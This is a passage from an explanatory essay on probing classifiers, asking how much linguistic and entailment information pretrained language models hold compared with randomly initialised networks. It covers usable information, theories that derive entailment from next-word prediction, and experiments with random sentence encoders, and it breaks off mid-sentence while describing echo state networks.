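# Pretrained versus randomly initialised representations: what pretraining adds to the linguistic and logical information a probe can extract

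## Probes, random networks and what "extractable" means

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal vectors to test whether they carry some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence or the part of speech of a word. Language researchers mainly use probes on pretrained networks, which have been trained on a general task, usually predicting words in a very large body of text, before being applied to a specific one. Pretraining doesn't use labels for nouns or valid inferences, but a probe can check, with little computation, how much grammar or logic the vectors carry.

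Probes also work surprisingly well on networks that were never trained. If a researcher fills the same architecture with random numbers, a probe can still extract a good deal of grammatical information from its vectors. Researchers therefore usually run the same probe on the pretrained and random networks and study the difference. How to interpret that difference depends on how they built the random network and what they mean by "extract".

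### From a sentence to a score

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, tested sentence vectors for ten properties, including the tense of the main verb. To probe for tense, a researcher feeds many sentences of known tense into the network, whose weights stay frozen. Each layer computes new vectors from the ones below it, and the researcher copies the vectors at a chosen layer, pooling them into one if the task concerns the whole sentence. Those vectors are the sentence's representation at that layer. The researcher then trains the probe on the representations of some sentences and scores it on others not used in training.

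Conneau and colleagues used 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing, with past and present tense equally common. They put each target verb form in only one of these sets, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising that "sensed" is past tense.

The simplest probe is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image networks, gave it the form

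$$\text{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

where $h_k$ is the vector at layer $k$. The probe computes one weighted sum of the coordinates per class, and the softmax turns these sums into probabilities. Only $W$ and $b$ learn anything. Fitting them is a convex problem, so there is no risk of getting stuck in a poor local optimum, and nothing flows back into the network. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system.

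Unlike a thermometer, a probe learns from the thing it measures. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the score as a function of the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the probe's own data. Belinkov also notes that people have taken a good score to show the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these words.

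### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so it involves a pair of sentences, whereas tense is a property of one. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, define three labels. The hypothesis is an entailment if it is necessarily true (or appropriate) whenever the premise is true, a contradiction if it is necessarily false whenever the premise is true, and neutral if neither holds.

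The annotator instructions in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) include examples of entailment, neutrality and contradiction, all with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The premise entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

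That last judgement assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same boat, but are unrelated if they refer to different ones. Bowman and colleagues reduced this ambiguity, but did not remove it, by having people write hypotheses about a particular photo caption. The labels in their corpus, SNLI, and in MultiNLI, a broader corpus by Williams and colleagues, are therefore human judgements about ordinary situations, not theorems. In both corpora, about 89% of individual judgements matched the majority label, and all five annotators agreed on about 58% of the pairs they checked. A probe that scores below 100% on NLI may therefore be falling short of a score that people do not reach either.

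### What counts as a random network

A randomly initialised network has the same architecture as the pretrained one, but its weights are untrained. In practice, researchers build these networks in several ways, some of which keep more of the training than others.

In the simplest version, every weight is random, including the word embeddings, which are the input vectors that represent single words or word pieces before the network adds context. Random embeddings still identify words. "Dog" gets the same arbitrary vector every time it occurs, so a probe with enough labelled examples can learn what goes with it. But the embeddings don't encode similarity between words, so "dog" is no closer to "puppy" than to "Tuesday".

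Much of the earlier work kept trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Conneau and colleagues ran their untrained encoders on fastText vectors, a widely used set of pretrained embeddings, and described the encoders as random projections of those embeddings. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, did the same with ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers above a component that computes each word's vector from its spelling. They kept that trained component and replaced every weight above it with random orthonormal matrices (roughly, random rotations).

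A more exact option exists for some models. The developers of Pythia, a family of open language models, published the weights from step 0, before any training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used these checkpoints as one of their baselines in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Any difference between such a checkpoint and the finished model is due entirely to training.

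Training also changes the overall size of the weights, and size alone affects how activations grow from layer to layer. To take this out of the comparison, Heap and colleagues also redrew each weight matrix from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the trained one. They made one version with redrawn embeddings and one that kept the trained embeddings. Neither is strictly an untrained network, since the mean and variance of each redrawn matrix come from training. In a harsher control, the network keeps its trained weights but every occurrence of a word gets a new random input vector. This destroys even the identity of words, so they expected results at chance.

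The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds to this list partly trained checkpoints and networks with only some blocks reset. It recommends that researchers report which kind they used, because each tests something different.

### A ladder of scores

A probe score of 87.8, to use Belinkov's example, is hard to interpret on its own. *Excess Separability* (2026) restates the consensus that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. A pretrained network has three natural controls, and their scores form an ordered series with the network's own.

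The lowest baseline is the majority guess, the score for always giving the most common label. It is 50% on the balanced tense task. For NLI, Williams and colleagues report 34.3% on SNLI and 36.5% on the MultiNLI test pairs drawn from the same genres as the training data. Beating this baseline shows only that the vectors carry some information about the label. Williams and colleagues also trained a model that represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, which discards word order, and it reached 80.6% on SNLI and 64.8% on MultiNLI. This model was trained for the task and was not a probe on a frozen network, but it shows that a model can score far above the majority guess using only the words.

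The next baseline applies the same probe to word embeddings alone, averaged if the task needs one vector per sentence. The improvement over the majority guess measures how much the probe can extract from the words without their context. It can be large for reasons that have little to do with understanding a sentence. In the tense data of Conneau and colleagues, the tense of the main verb is also the majority tense of the whole sentence in 95.2% of test cases, so an average over the words will usually indicate the correct tense.

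The next rung is the random baseline, the score of the same probe on a randomly initialised network. If that network uses the same embeddings as the rung below, the difference between the two scores isolates the effect of the architecture's untrained mixing of words. This effect can be a large gain or a loss. Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and found that its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, with the biggest improvement at the first nonlinearity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that passing trained embeddings through random layers made a probe for the map coordinates of place names worse, reducing the share of variance it explained from about 0.45 to about 0.38.

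The pretrained network's lead over the random baseline is the part of its score that can be credited to learning. The size of that lead depends on whether the baseline's embeddings are random or trained. In an invented example, a probe scores 60% on a fully random network, 75% on trained embeddings under random layers, and 85% on the pretrained network. Pretraining as a whole has added 25 points, and the layers above the embeddings account for 10 of them. Both figures are correct, so a paper that reports either one as "the effect of pretraining" must also say which random network it used for readers to interpret it.

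Researchers can also add intermediate baselines. Tenney and colleagues gave their word-embedding probe one or two neighbouring words on each side. A contextual network that beats this baseline must be supplying information from further away in the sentence. Comparisons with these baselines do not show whether the network uses the property in its own predictions, a limitation Belinkov counts among the main ones in probing.

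### Why no network can add information

There is an argument that the top two rungs ought to be level. It starts from mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power. For a label $Y$ and an input $X$,

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty left once the observer knows $X$. A network computes its representation $R$ from the sentence $S$ and from nothing else about the example. The data processing inequality then says that

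$$I(Y;R) \le I(Y;S).$$

Computation can lose information about the label. It can never add any.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew the consequence for probing. Assume that the network, in their case the pretrained model BERT, never gives two different sentences the same vectors. Then some function turns the vectors back into the sentence, and one can apply the inequality twice, once going in and once coming back:

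$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I(Y;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) = I(Y;S).$$

The quantities at the two ends are equal, so those in between are equal too. BERT's vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about syntax as the plain sentence does. On this view, a perfect probe measures how far a sentence determines its labels, which is a fact about language, and reveals nothing about the network.

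The proof requires only that BERT give different sentences different vectors, which a random network does too. Pimentel and colleagues considered this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved it for decoder-only transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If the network's components are smooth, the squared distance between the final vectors of two different prompts is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Some weights give the two prompts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere, and weights drawn from any distribution with a density will keep the prompts distinct with probability one. They also showed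 that a step of gradient descent cannot concentrate the distribution of weights on the measure-zero set where the vectors coincide, so the property holds after training too.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. Rounding could in principle merge two vectors, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. For the older recurrent encoders in the probing literature, we have only the counting argument, which is plausible but not a proof. Still, it seems safe to say that a random network usually loses little or no information. If probes measured mutual information, pretrained and random networks would therefore score about the same.

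Pretrained and random networks do not score the same in practice, and measurements by Pimentel and colleagues suggest why. They estimated how many bits of information about part of speech a strong probe could extract from multilingual BERT and from fastText embeddings in eleven languages. BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so by the data-processing inequality BERT's vector must carry at least as much information about part of speech. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of fitting the probe on a finite amount of data. Although they made their probes as powerful as they could, the estimates still depended on how hard the information was to extract. They ended by asking the field to define "ease of extraction" properly, but did not attempt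 a definition themselves.

### Usable information

A definition had in fact appeared a little earlier, and Pimentel and colleagues mention it as a possible exception. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, keep the shape of mutual information and restrict the observer. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that the observer may use, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the lowest average log loss that any member of the set can reach:

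$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right].$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$, given $x$, assigns to the true label $y$. Write $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ for the same quantity when the predictor sees no input and can only learn how common each label is. The usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

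If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller $\mathcal{V}$, the data processing inequality fails, which Xu and colleagues regard as the point of the definition. In their example, a message and its encrypted form have the same mutual information with any prediction target, since unlimited computation can break the code. For a reader who cannot break it, the encrypted form contains almost no usable information, and decryption creates usable information. The inequality still holds for mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a good feature makes existing information more usable but creates no new information.

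A smaller example, simple enough to work through by hand, uses two fair, independent bits $b_1$ and $b_2$. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

| $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Product $b_1b_2$ | Label | $b_1 + b_2 - 2b_1b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The label's two values are equally likely, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The two input bits together determine the label, so $H(Y \mid X)$ is 0 and the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is 1 bit.

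An observer restricted to linear probes gives each pair a score $z = c + w_1b_1 + w_2b_2$ and converts it into a probability that the label is 1. It needs high scores for (0,1) and (1,0) and low scores for (0,0) and (1,1). But the scores in each class add up to $2c + w_1 + w_2$, so the two classes have the same average score whatever the weights are. Because log loss is convex, the probe does best by setting every score to zero and predicting a probability of one half each time, which gives a loss of 1 bit per example. The loss would also be 1 bit without the input, so the linearly usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$.

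If we add the product $b_1b_2$ as a third coordinate, the label equals a weighted sum of the three coordinates in every row, as the last column of the table shows. A probe can scale up this sum to make its predictions arbitrarily confident, so the loss goes to 0 and the usable information is the full 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the multiplication has made it accessible to a linear probe.

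Accuracy would be misleading here. The linear rule "answer 1 unless both bits are 0" gets three of the four pairs right, so a linear probe can reach 75% accuracy even though the linearly usable information is exactly zero.

Some NLI pairs have this structure. Suppose the premise and the hypothesis can each be either "The door is open" or "The door is not open". The pair is a contradiction when exactly one of the two sentences contains "not", which is an exclusive-or across the sentences. A linear probe whose input is the two sentence vectors side by side faces the problem in the table. In their sentence-encoding models, Williams and colleagues also gave the classifier the difference and the element-wise product of the two vectors, and the products can supply the missing coordinate. A researcher who builds a probe's input this way has done some of the computation for the network, whether it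 is pretrained or random.

The example also shows why random baselines are high. We can replace the product with the output of one random unit, $\max(0, w_1b_1 + w_2b_2)$, whose two weights are drawn independently and symmetrically around zero. Half the time, the weights have opposite signs. The unit's four outputs then break the equality of averages that made the linear probe fail, and the two classes become separable. With ten such units, all ten fail in about one draw in a thousand. Random layers thus create linearly usable information without training, an effect whose general form is known as Cover's theorem.

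A random layer cannot select the combinations of features that are useful for a task. Two bits have only one product, but a vector with 300 coordinates has 44,850 pairwise products, and a random unit responds to a blend of them. The probe therefore has to learn the combination it needs from a limited number of labelled examples. Training can give a useful combination its own direction, which a linear probe can find quickly. Using the terms of Xu and colleagues, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) state in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the mutual information with the task can stay about equal between an earlier and a later state of the same model while the usable information rises.

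"Extractable" has a definite meaning only once someone names the class of probes. With linear probes, a pretrained network can have a wide lead over a random one. As the class of probes and the labelled data grow, both networks approach the same mutual information and the lead shrinks towards zero. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the strongest probe available, which is right for estimating mutual information but unhelpful for comparing two networks that have the same amount of it. In practice, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, observe that accuracy with a flexible probe does not substantially favour pretrained representations over random ones. To account for the probe's effort, they counted the bits needed to send the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already tested how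 well the same probe could memorise randomly assigned labels.

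## Why predicting text should teach a model about entailment

Pretraining can make a combination of features easy for a probe to find, but only if that combination helps the network with its training task. Pretraining uses no entailment labels, so any pressure to represent entailment must come from the text, in particular from how people choose what to write next.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, give the example of a person who has just written "I have two cats." The next sentence is unlikely to be "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence, or "I have a cat", which follows from the first sentence and tells the reader nothing new. "One is orange" is fine, because it is consistent and informative. How likely a sentence is to come next therefore depends partly on whether the earlier text entails or contradicts it,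 and a model that predicts continuations well should learn some of that dependence.

### From speakers to a formula

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They treat the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ when $y$ is true in every world where $x$ is. If John can have zero, one, two or three cats, there are four possible worlds. "John has at least two cats" is true in two of them, and "John has at least one cat" is true in those two and in the world where he has exactly one, so the first sentence entails the second.

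A language model's training texts come from speakers who each have beliefs about the world and choose one sentence at a time. The training data contains only their sentences, not their beliefs, so the distribution the model learns is an average over speakers with different beliefs.

In the simplest model, a speaker picks each sentence uniformly at random from all the sentences they believe. If $x$ entails $y$, everyone who could have said $x$ also believes $y$, so after saying $x$ they are as likely to say $y$ as to repeat $x$. If $x$ does not entail $y$, some speakers who believe $x$ don't believe $y$, so on average $y is less likely to follow $x$ than a repeat of $x$ is. Entailment therefore holds exactly when $p(x,y) = p(x,x)$, where $p(x,y)$ is the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$.

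Nobody talks like that, so Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also define a "Gricean" speaker, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to be informative without saying too much. Having said $x$, a Gricean speaker with beliefs $w$ says $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big).$$

$I(y \mid x; w)$ is the information that $y$ gives a listener about $w$ beyond what $x$ gave. The cost $c(y)$ could be the length of the sentence, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of information relative to cost. The derivation needs two strong assumptions. The cost of a sentence can't depend on what came before it, and the listener must take in all the information in a sentence the first time, so that a sentence entailed by earlier ones adds exactly zero information.

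Low probability alone is a poor sign of entailment, since $y$ may be rare after $x$ simply because it is long. The remedy is to compare $y$ with the option of stopping. Averaging over speakers gives

$$\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x,\text{end})} = e^{\,c(\text{end}) - c(y)} \cdot A(x,y),$$

where "end" marks the end of the text and $A(x,y)$ is a weighted average of $\exp(\alpha I(y \mid x; w))$ over the beliefs of people who might have said $x$. If $x$ entails $y$, the information is zero for all of them and the average is 1. Only the cost is left. To cancel the cost, put $y$ in place of $x$. Every sentence entails itself, so $p(y,y)/p(y,\text{end})$ equals the cost factor alone. Dividing the first ratio by the second and taking the logarithm gives the entailment score:

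$$\hat{E}(x,y) = \log p(x,y) - \log p(x,\text{end}) - \log p(y,y) + \log p(y,\text{end}) = \log A(x,y).$$

A score of zero means that $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it would be after itself.

In this example with invented counts, $x$ is "I have two cats", and 100,000 of every trillion texts consist only of $x$.

| $y$ | $x$ then $y$ | $y$ then $y$ | $y$ then end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a cat | 2,000 | 8,000 | 400,000 | $\ln(0.02/0.02) = 0$ |
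| I have a dog | 40,000 | 6,000 | 300,000 | $\ln(0.4/0.02) \approx 3.0$ |
| I don't have a cat | 1 | 500 | 50,000 | $\ln(0.00001/0.01) \approx -6.9$ |

The entailed sentence scores zero, the neutral one well above zero and the contradiction far below.

The converse, that a zero score implies entailment, does not always hold. People who believe $y$ raise the average $A(x,y)$ above 1 when $y$ is informative, and people who disbelieve it lower the average, so the two effects can cancel and give a zero score without entailment. According to an erratum to the 2022 paper, which Merrill, Wu and colleagues restate, this can happen with rare pairs that nearly contradict each other.

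### How much text the test needs

The theorem applies to a model that has learned every probability perfectly. One could instead count sentence pairs in a corpus, but Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that the text needed for a reliable score grows about 21-fold with each extra word. Four-word sentences would require roughly $10^{10}$ training sentences, about the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about $10^{17}$, or ten million times as many.

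A language model can generalise to sentences it has never seen, which avoids the counting problem, but the score also depends on $p(y,y)$, the probability that someone says $y$ twice in a row. Such texts are rare, so a model can estimate their probability badly with almost no increase in its training loss. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore doubted that the test would work on real neural models. They tried it on a toy language with three worlds and seven utterances, using up to ten million texts from simulated Gricean speakers. Scores for entailed pairs were on average much closer to zero than scores for other pairs. A trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the two before it, separated entailed pairs from the others better than raw counts did.

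They also proved, more generally, that if differences in meaning affect the probability of some text, there is a function of text probabilities that recovers entailment. The proof does not show how to find this function, which may not even be computable. The entailments may therefore be in the distribution without being usable information for any particular observer.

### Real models, with the sign reversed

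Merrill, Wu and colleagues then tested the score on the smallest and largest public versions of six families of language models: GPT-2, OPT, Llama-1, Llama-2 and the chat models Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. They used four general entailment datasets built by crowd workers: RTE, MultiNLI, WaNLI (written with the help of an AI model) and ANLI (an adversarial set). They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single class, non-entailment. They also generated small targeted sets, each covering one construction.

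Their measure was ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen entailed pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-entailed one. Guessing gives 50. The score separated the classes imperfectly but above chance on all four general datasets. It also beat a baseline that uses only sentence length, which an earlier version of *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) describes as the best of four scores: the length of the premise, the length of the hypothesis, or the inverse of either. Models that were better at predicting text generally separated the classes better.

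But entailed continuations scored higher than neutral ones. The theory predicts the opposite, because neutral continuations add information. Contradictions can't explain the reversal, since the results were qualitatively similar when Merrill, Wu and colleagues left them out. A small regression fitted to the four log probabilities also produced mostly reversed signs, with smaller weights on the two terms that involve only $y$.

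On the targeted sets, the better direction depended on the type of sentence. The reversed score worked better for passives, for quantifiers such as "all" and "some", and for sentences with an indirect object. The original direction mostly worked better for numbers. It also worked better for the connectives "and" and "or", where, for example, "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia".

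The reversed score could just be detecting repeated words, since an entailed hypothesis often reuses the vocabulary of its premise and language models are prone to copying. The length baseline doesn't rule this out, but the passives are some evidence against it. "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", even though both hypotheses take one name and one verb from the premise.

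Merrill, Wu and colleagues think the problem is the model of the speaker. They took runs of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and a question-and-answer site, and looked for cases where the first five entailed the sixth. Two classifiers had to agree on each case before the researchers checked it by hand. They confirmed entailment for between 0.24% (Wikipedia) and 1.88% (a news collection) of the final sentences. They estimate that a Gricean speaker, who could nearly always say something informative instead, would produce an entailed sentence at a rate of at most $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%. Around 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions, as when a reviewer complained about finding a lemon in a beer and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

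Repetition might make sense if listeners sometimes miss a sentence. To cancel this effect, Merrill, Wu and colleagues repeated the first sentence several times before computing the score, which should have restored the original direction but didn't. They prefer the explanation that a premise can prepare the reader for its conclusion. If the cost of $y$ is lower after a helpful $x$, the score gains a term for the reduction, and this term may outweigh the penalty for redundancy. This explanation would also fit the exception for connectives, because "I saw James" does not prepare the reader for Olivia.

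This account is plausible, but they devised it after seeing the results, and their one further check gave what they call weak evidence. Adding irrelevant sentences to the premise lowered the score in all the largest models but had inconsistent effects in the smaller ones. They also acknowledge that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could reverse the sign, even if human writers played no part. The weaker claim that the probabilities of sentence pairs carry information about entailment still stands, but the 2022 theory does not correctly describe how that information gets there.

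### One model from its untrained state

Merrill, Wu and colleagues also ran the reversed test on successive training checkpoints of the language model Pythia-12b. The ROC-AUC rose throughout training, and it rose sharply on RTE, MultiNLI and WaNLI at the same time, at around one billion tokens (roughly 500 training steps). They interpret this sharp rise as a possible phase transition in which generally useful features emerge.

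This is unusually clean evidence for comparing pretrained and random networks, because only the weights change between checkpoints and there is no probe that could learn the task itself. A network that gave every token the same probability would have an entailment score of zero for every pair, since the sentence lengths cancel in the formula, and its ROC-AUC would be 50. A freshly initialised language model is usually close to that state, so the high random baselines that complicate probing have no obvious counterpart here. However, the curve covers only one model and is based on its output probabilities rather than its hidden vectors.

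### From good predictions to linear features

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, link output probabilities to linear probes. They observe that many classification tasks amount to completing a sentence. For example, one can classify a film review by adding "This movie is" and checking whether the model gives more probability to words like "good" or words like "boring". This comparison is a weighted sum of next-word probabilities, so it is a linear classifier.

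They call a task "natural" if a linear classifier on the true next-word probabilities, with no weight larger than $B$, can bring the classification loss down to some small value $\tau$. For a model that is close to the best possible predictor, they prove that

$$\text{loss} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the model's average log loss on the next word exceeds the minimum, and $\gamma$ is roughly the share of the pretraining text that resembles the task. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which guarantees that a small excess in log loss means a small error in the probabilities. A classifier with bounded weights can magnify that error only by a limited amount. Dividing by $\gamma$ covers the worst case, in which all of the model's errors fall on the task's texts.

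With $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the second term is 0.14 if the task's texts are distributed like the pretraining text ($\gamma = 1$), and about 4.5 if the task's texts make up a thousandth of the pretraining text. The theorem covers hinge loss, and a classifier that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of only 1, so the bound is worthless in the second case. Saunshi and colleagues also derive a tighter version, which helps if the model's errors are spread evenly.

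A probe takes a hidden vector as input, not a list of word probabilities, so the argument needs another step. Saunshi and colleagues prove a similar bound for the average of the model's output word embeddings, weighted by the predicted probabilities. This average is a linear function of the final hidden vector if the softmax's normalising term has a particular quadratic form. In GPT-2, the quadratic form fits well, but the linear relation holds only loosely. The best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the average's squared length unexplained, depending on the dataset.

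Linear classifiers on the hidden vector were more accurate than the theory explains. They reached 87.5% on a sentiment task and 90.7% on a news-topic task, against 83.3% and 84.6% for the averaged embeddings. When Saunshi and colleagues instead used a random projection to compress the predicted probabilities to the same number of dimensions, accuracy fell to 67.5% on sentiment and 58.5% on news topics. The trained embeddings evidently preserve distinctions that a random projection loses.

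None of their tasks was NLI, and it isn't obvious that NLI is natural in their sense. One could add "Does the second sentence follow?" after a premise and a hypothesis, then compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The guarantee would then depend on how the people who wrote the pretraining text would have continued such a passage. If they would rarely have used either word next, $B$ would have to be large and the bound would be loose.

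### Can form alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model can't, even in principle, learn meaning from text alone. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those forms and the things outside language that people use them to communicate. A language model's training data contain only form, so in their view no amount of text can supply that relation.

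Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable used by two English speakers on separate islands and learns, from statistics alone, to imitate one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult, it can offer only vague praise, because it has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object. When she asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, it has no useful reply. In a second example, a model trains on Java code without seeing a program run, and then has to give a program's output.

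Current language models give useful answers to requests like the one about the bear, but this doesn't cleanly refute the argument, since developers also train them on human feedback and often on images, not just text. The entailment score rests on a more direct reply, which is that speakers choose forms because of what they mean, so their choices leave evidence of meaning in the text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen note that others had raised this argument speculatively before they formalised it, including Julian Michael in his 2020 essay on the debate, *To Dissect an Octopus*.

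The two sides may disagree less about NLI than they seem to, because an NLI probe tests only for the relation between the sentences. Under the theorem, one can recover which sets of worlds lie inside which others, but not what the worlds are. Someone could know that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" and still be unable to pick out a cat. Bender and Koller would not count that as knowing the meaning. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen adopt the view that grasping meaning consists in judging such relations, which gives that knowledge considerable weight. Bender and Koller also allow that a pretrained model may capture "a potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection of the actual meaning", and that NLI labels add information beyond form.

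Their empirical warning matters more for probing. They cite McCoy and colleagues, who found that BERT's success on MultiNLI relied on shortcuts such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis. On pairs designed to defeat those shortcuts, BERT scored well below chance. A pretrained network could therefore beat a randomly initialised one on an NLI probe mainly because it represents word overlap better.

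### From output probabilities to a probe

If predicting text teaches a model about entailment, an NLI probe should do better on a pretrained network than on the same network with random weights, and the gap should grow during training and be larger for better language models. The gap should also depend on the training text, because a model trained on isolated sentences would miss the evidence provided by the order of sentences.

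Neither theory predicts how large the lead should be. The inequality from Saunshi and colleagues sets an upper limit on the loss of a good predictor. For an untrained network, $\epsilon$ is large, so the limit is loose and random features might still do well.

A signal in the output probabilities also doesn't have to be linearly readable in the hidden vectors. The log probability of the next word is the dot product of the hidden vector with that word's output embedding, minus a normalising term. The log probability of $y$ after $x$ is the sum of these log probabilities over the words of $y$. A linear probe on the hidden vectors can't form the dot products, for the same reason that it couldn't solve the exclusive-or example without the product coordinate. Two of the four terms in the entailment score also come from texts the network never processes when it reads the pair, namely $y$ repeated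 and $y$ alone. The network may still compute something like entailment while making its predictions and store it in a direction that a linear probe can read, but the theorem doesn't require it.

A probe can handle the reversed sign, because it learns from labels which direction means entailment. But if high scores indicate entailment for passives and low scores indicate it for "and" and "or", a linear probe needs another feature to tell the constructions apart. Logical connectives therefore need separate tests, such as those on models trained on propositional logic.

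Many NLI probes are even further from the theory, because the encoder processes the premise and the hypothesis separately and only the probe receives both. The encoder therefore cannot represent the hypothesis as redundant given the premise. It can only produce two vectors that are easy to compare, and random encoders do that fairly well.

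## Random sentence encoders on classification and entailment tasks

SICK is a dataset of sentence pairs with the three NLI labels, and always giving its most common label scores 56.7%. Conneau and colleagues ran the sentences through a recurrent network with random weights, trained a probe on the resulting vectors, and got 80.8%. With the same kind of network trained on about a million labelled NLI pairs, the probe scored 84.5%. The random network therefore achieved about 87% of the trained network's improvement over always giving the most common label.

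Conneau and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM with max-pooling. An LSTM reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state, using gates to control how much of the old state it keeps at each word. The bidirectional version reads the sentence in both directions, and max-pooling then takes the highest value of each coordinate across all the words. Conneau and colleagues concluded that this architecture must "encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations".

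Their results give that conclusion mixed support. Averaging the fastText word vectors that the network took as input scored 78.9%, so the random LSTM added only 1.9 points. Two other untrained encoders did worse than averaging.

| Encoder, on the same fastText vectors | Untrained | Trained to predict the next sentence | Trained on NLI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, max-pooling | 80.8 | 80.0 | 84.5 |
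| LSTM, last state only | 71.6 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| Convolutional network | 61.6 | 79.5 | 82.0 |

If the order of sentences carries evidence about entailment, as Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen argue, then training a network to predict the next sentence should help with entailment tasks. Conneau and colleagues trained three encoders this way on 30 million sentences from books. Compared with their random versions, the convolutional network gained 17.9 points and the max-pooled LSTM lost 0.8, but all three encoders ended up within about a point of the averaged word vectors. The apparent benefit of pretraining depended almost entirely on how much information from the input the random version of each architecture had lost. Only training on entailment labels made all three clearly better than the averaged word vectors.

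### Three encoders with nothing to train

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, sought the best possible scores without training an encoder. They built three kinds of encoder with random weights and trained only a linear probe on top. All three take pretrained GloVe vectors as input, 300-dimensional word embeddings learned from web text. None of these encoders is therefore entirely random, and a good score may depend heavily on what GloVe learned.

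The simplest is a random projection. It multiplies every word vector $e_i$ by the same random matrix $W$ and pools the results:

$$h = \text{pool}(We_1, \dots, We_n).$$

For a 4,096-dimensional output, $W$ has 4,096 rows and 300 columns, with entries drawn uniformly between about −0.058 and 0.058. The pooling takes the mean or the maximum, and an optional last step sets negative values to zero. Word order does not affect the result.

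The random LSTM has the same bidirectional design that Conneau and colleagues used. Its state at each word depends on the words before it (or after it, in the backward direction), so two sentences with the same words in a different order get different vectors.

An echo state network is also recurrent but has no gates. In the version that Wieting and Kiela ran, the state after word $i$ is

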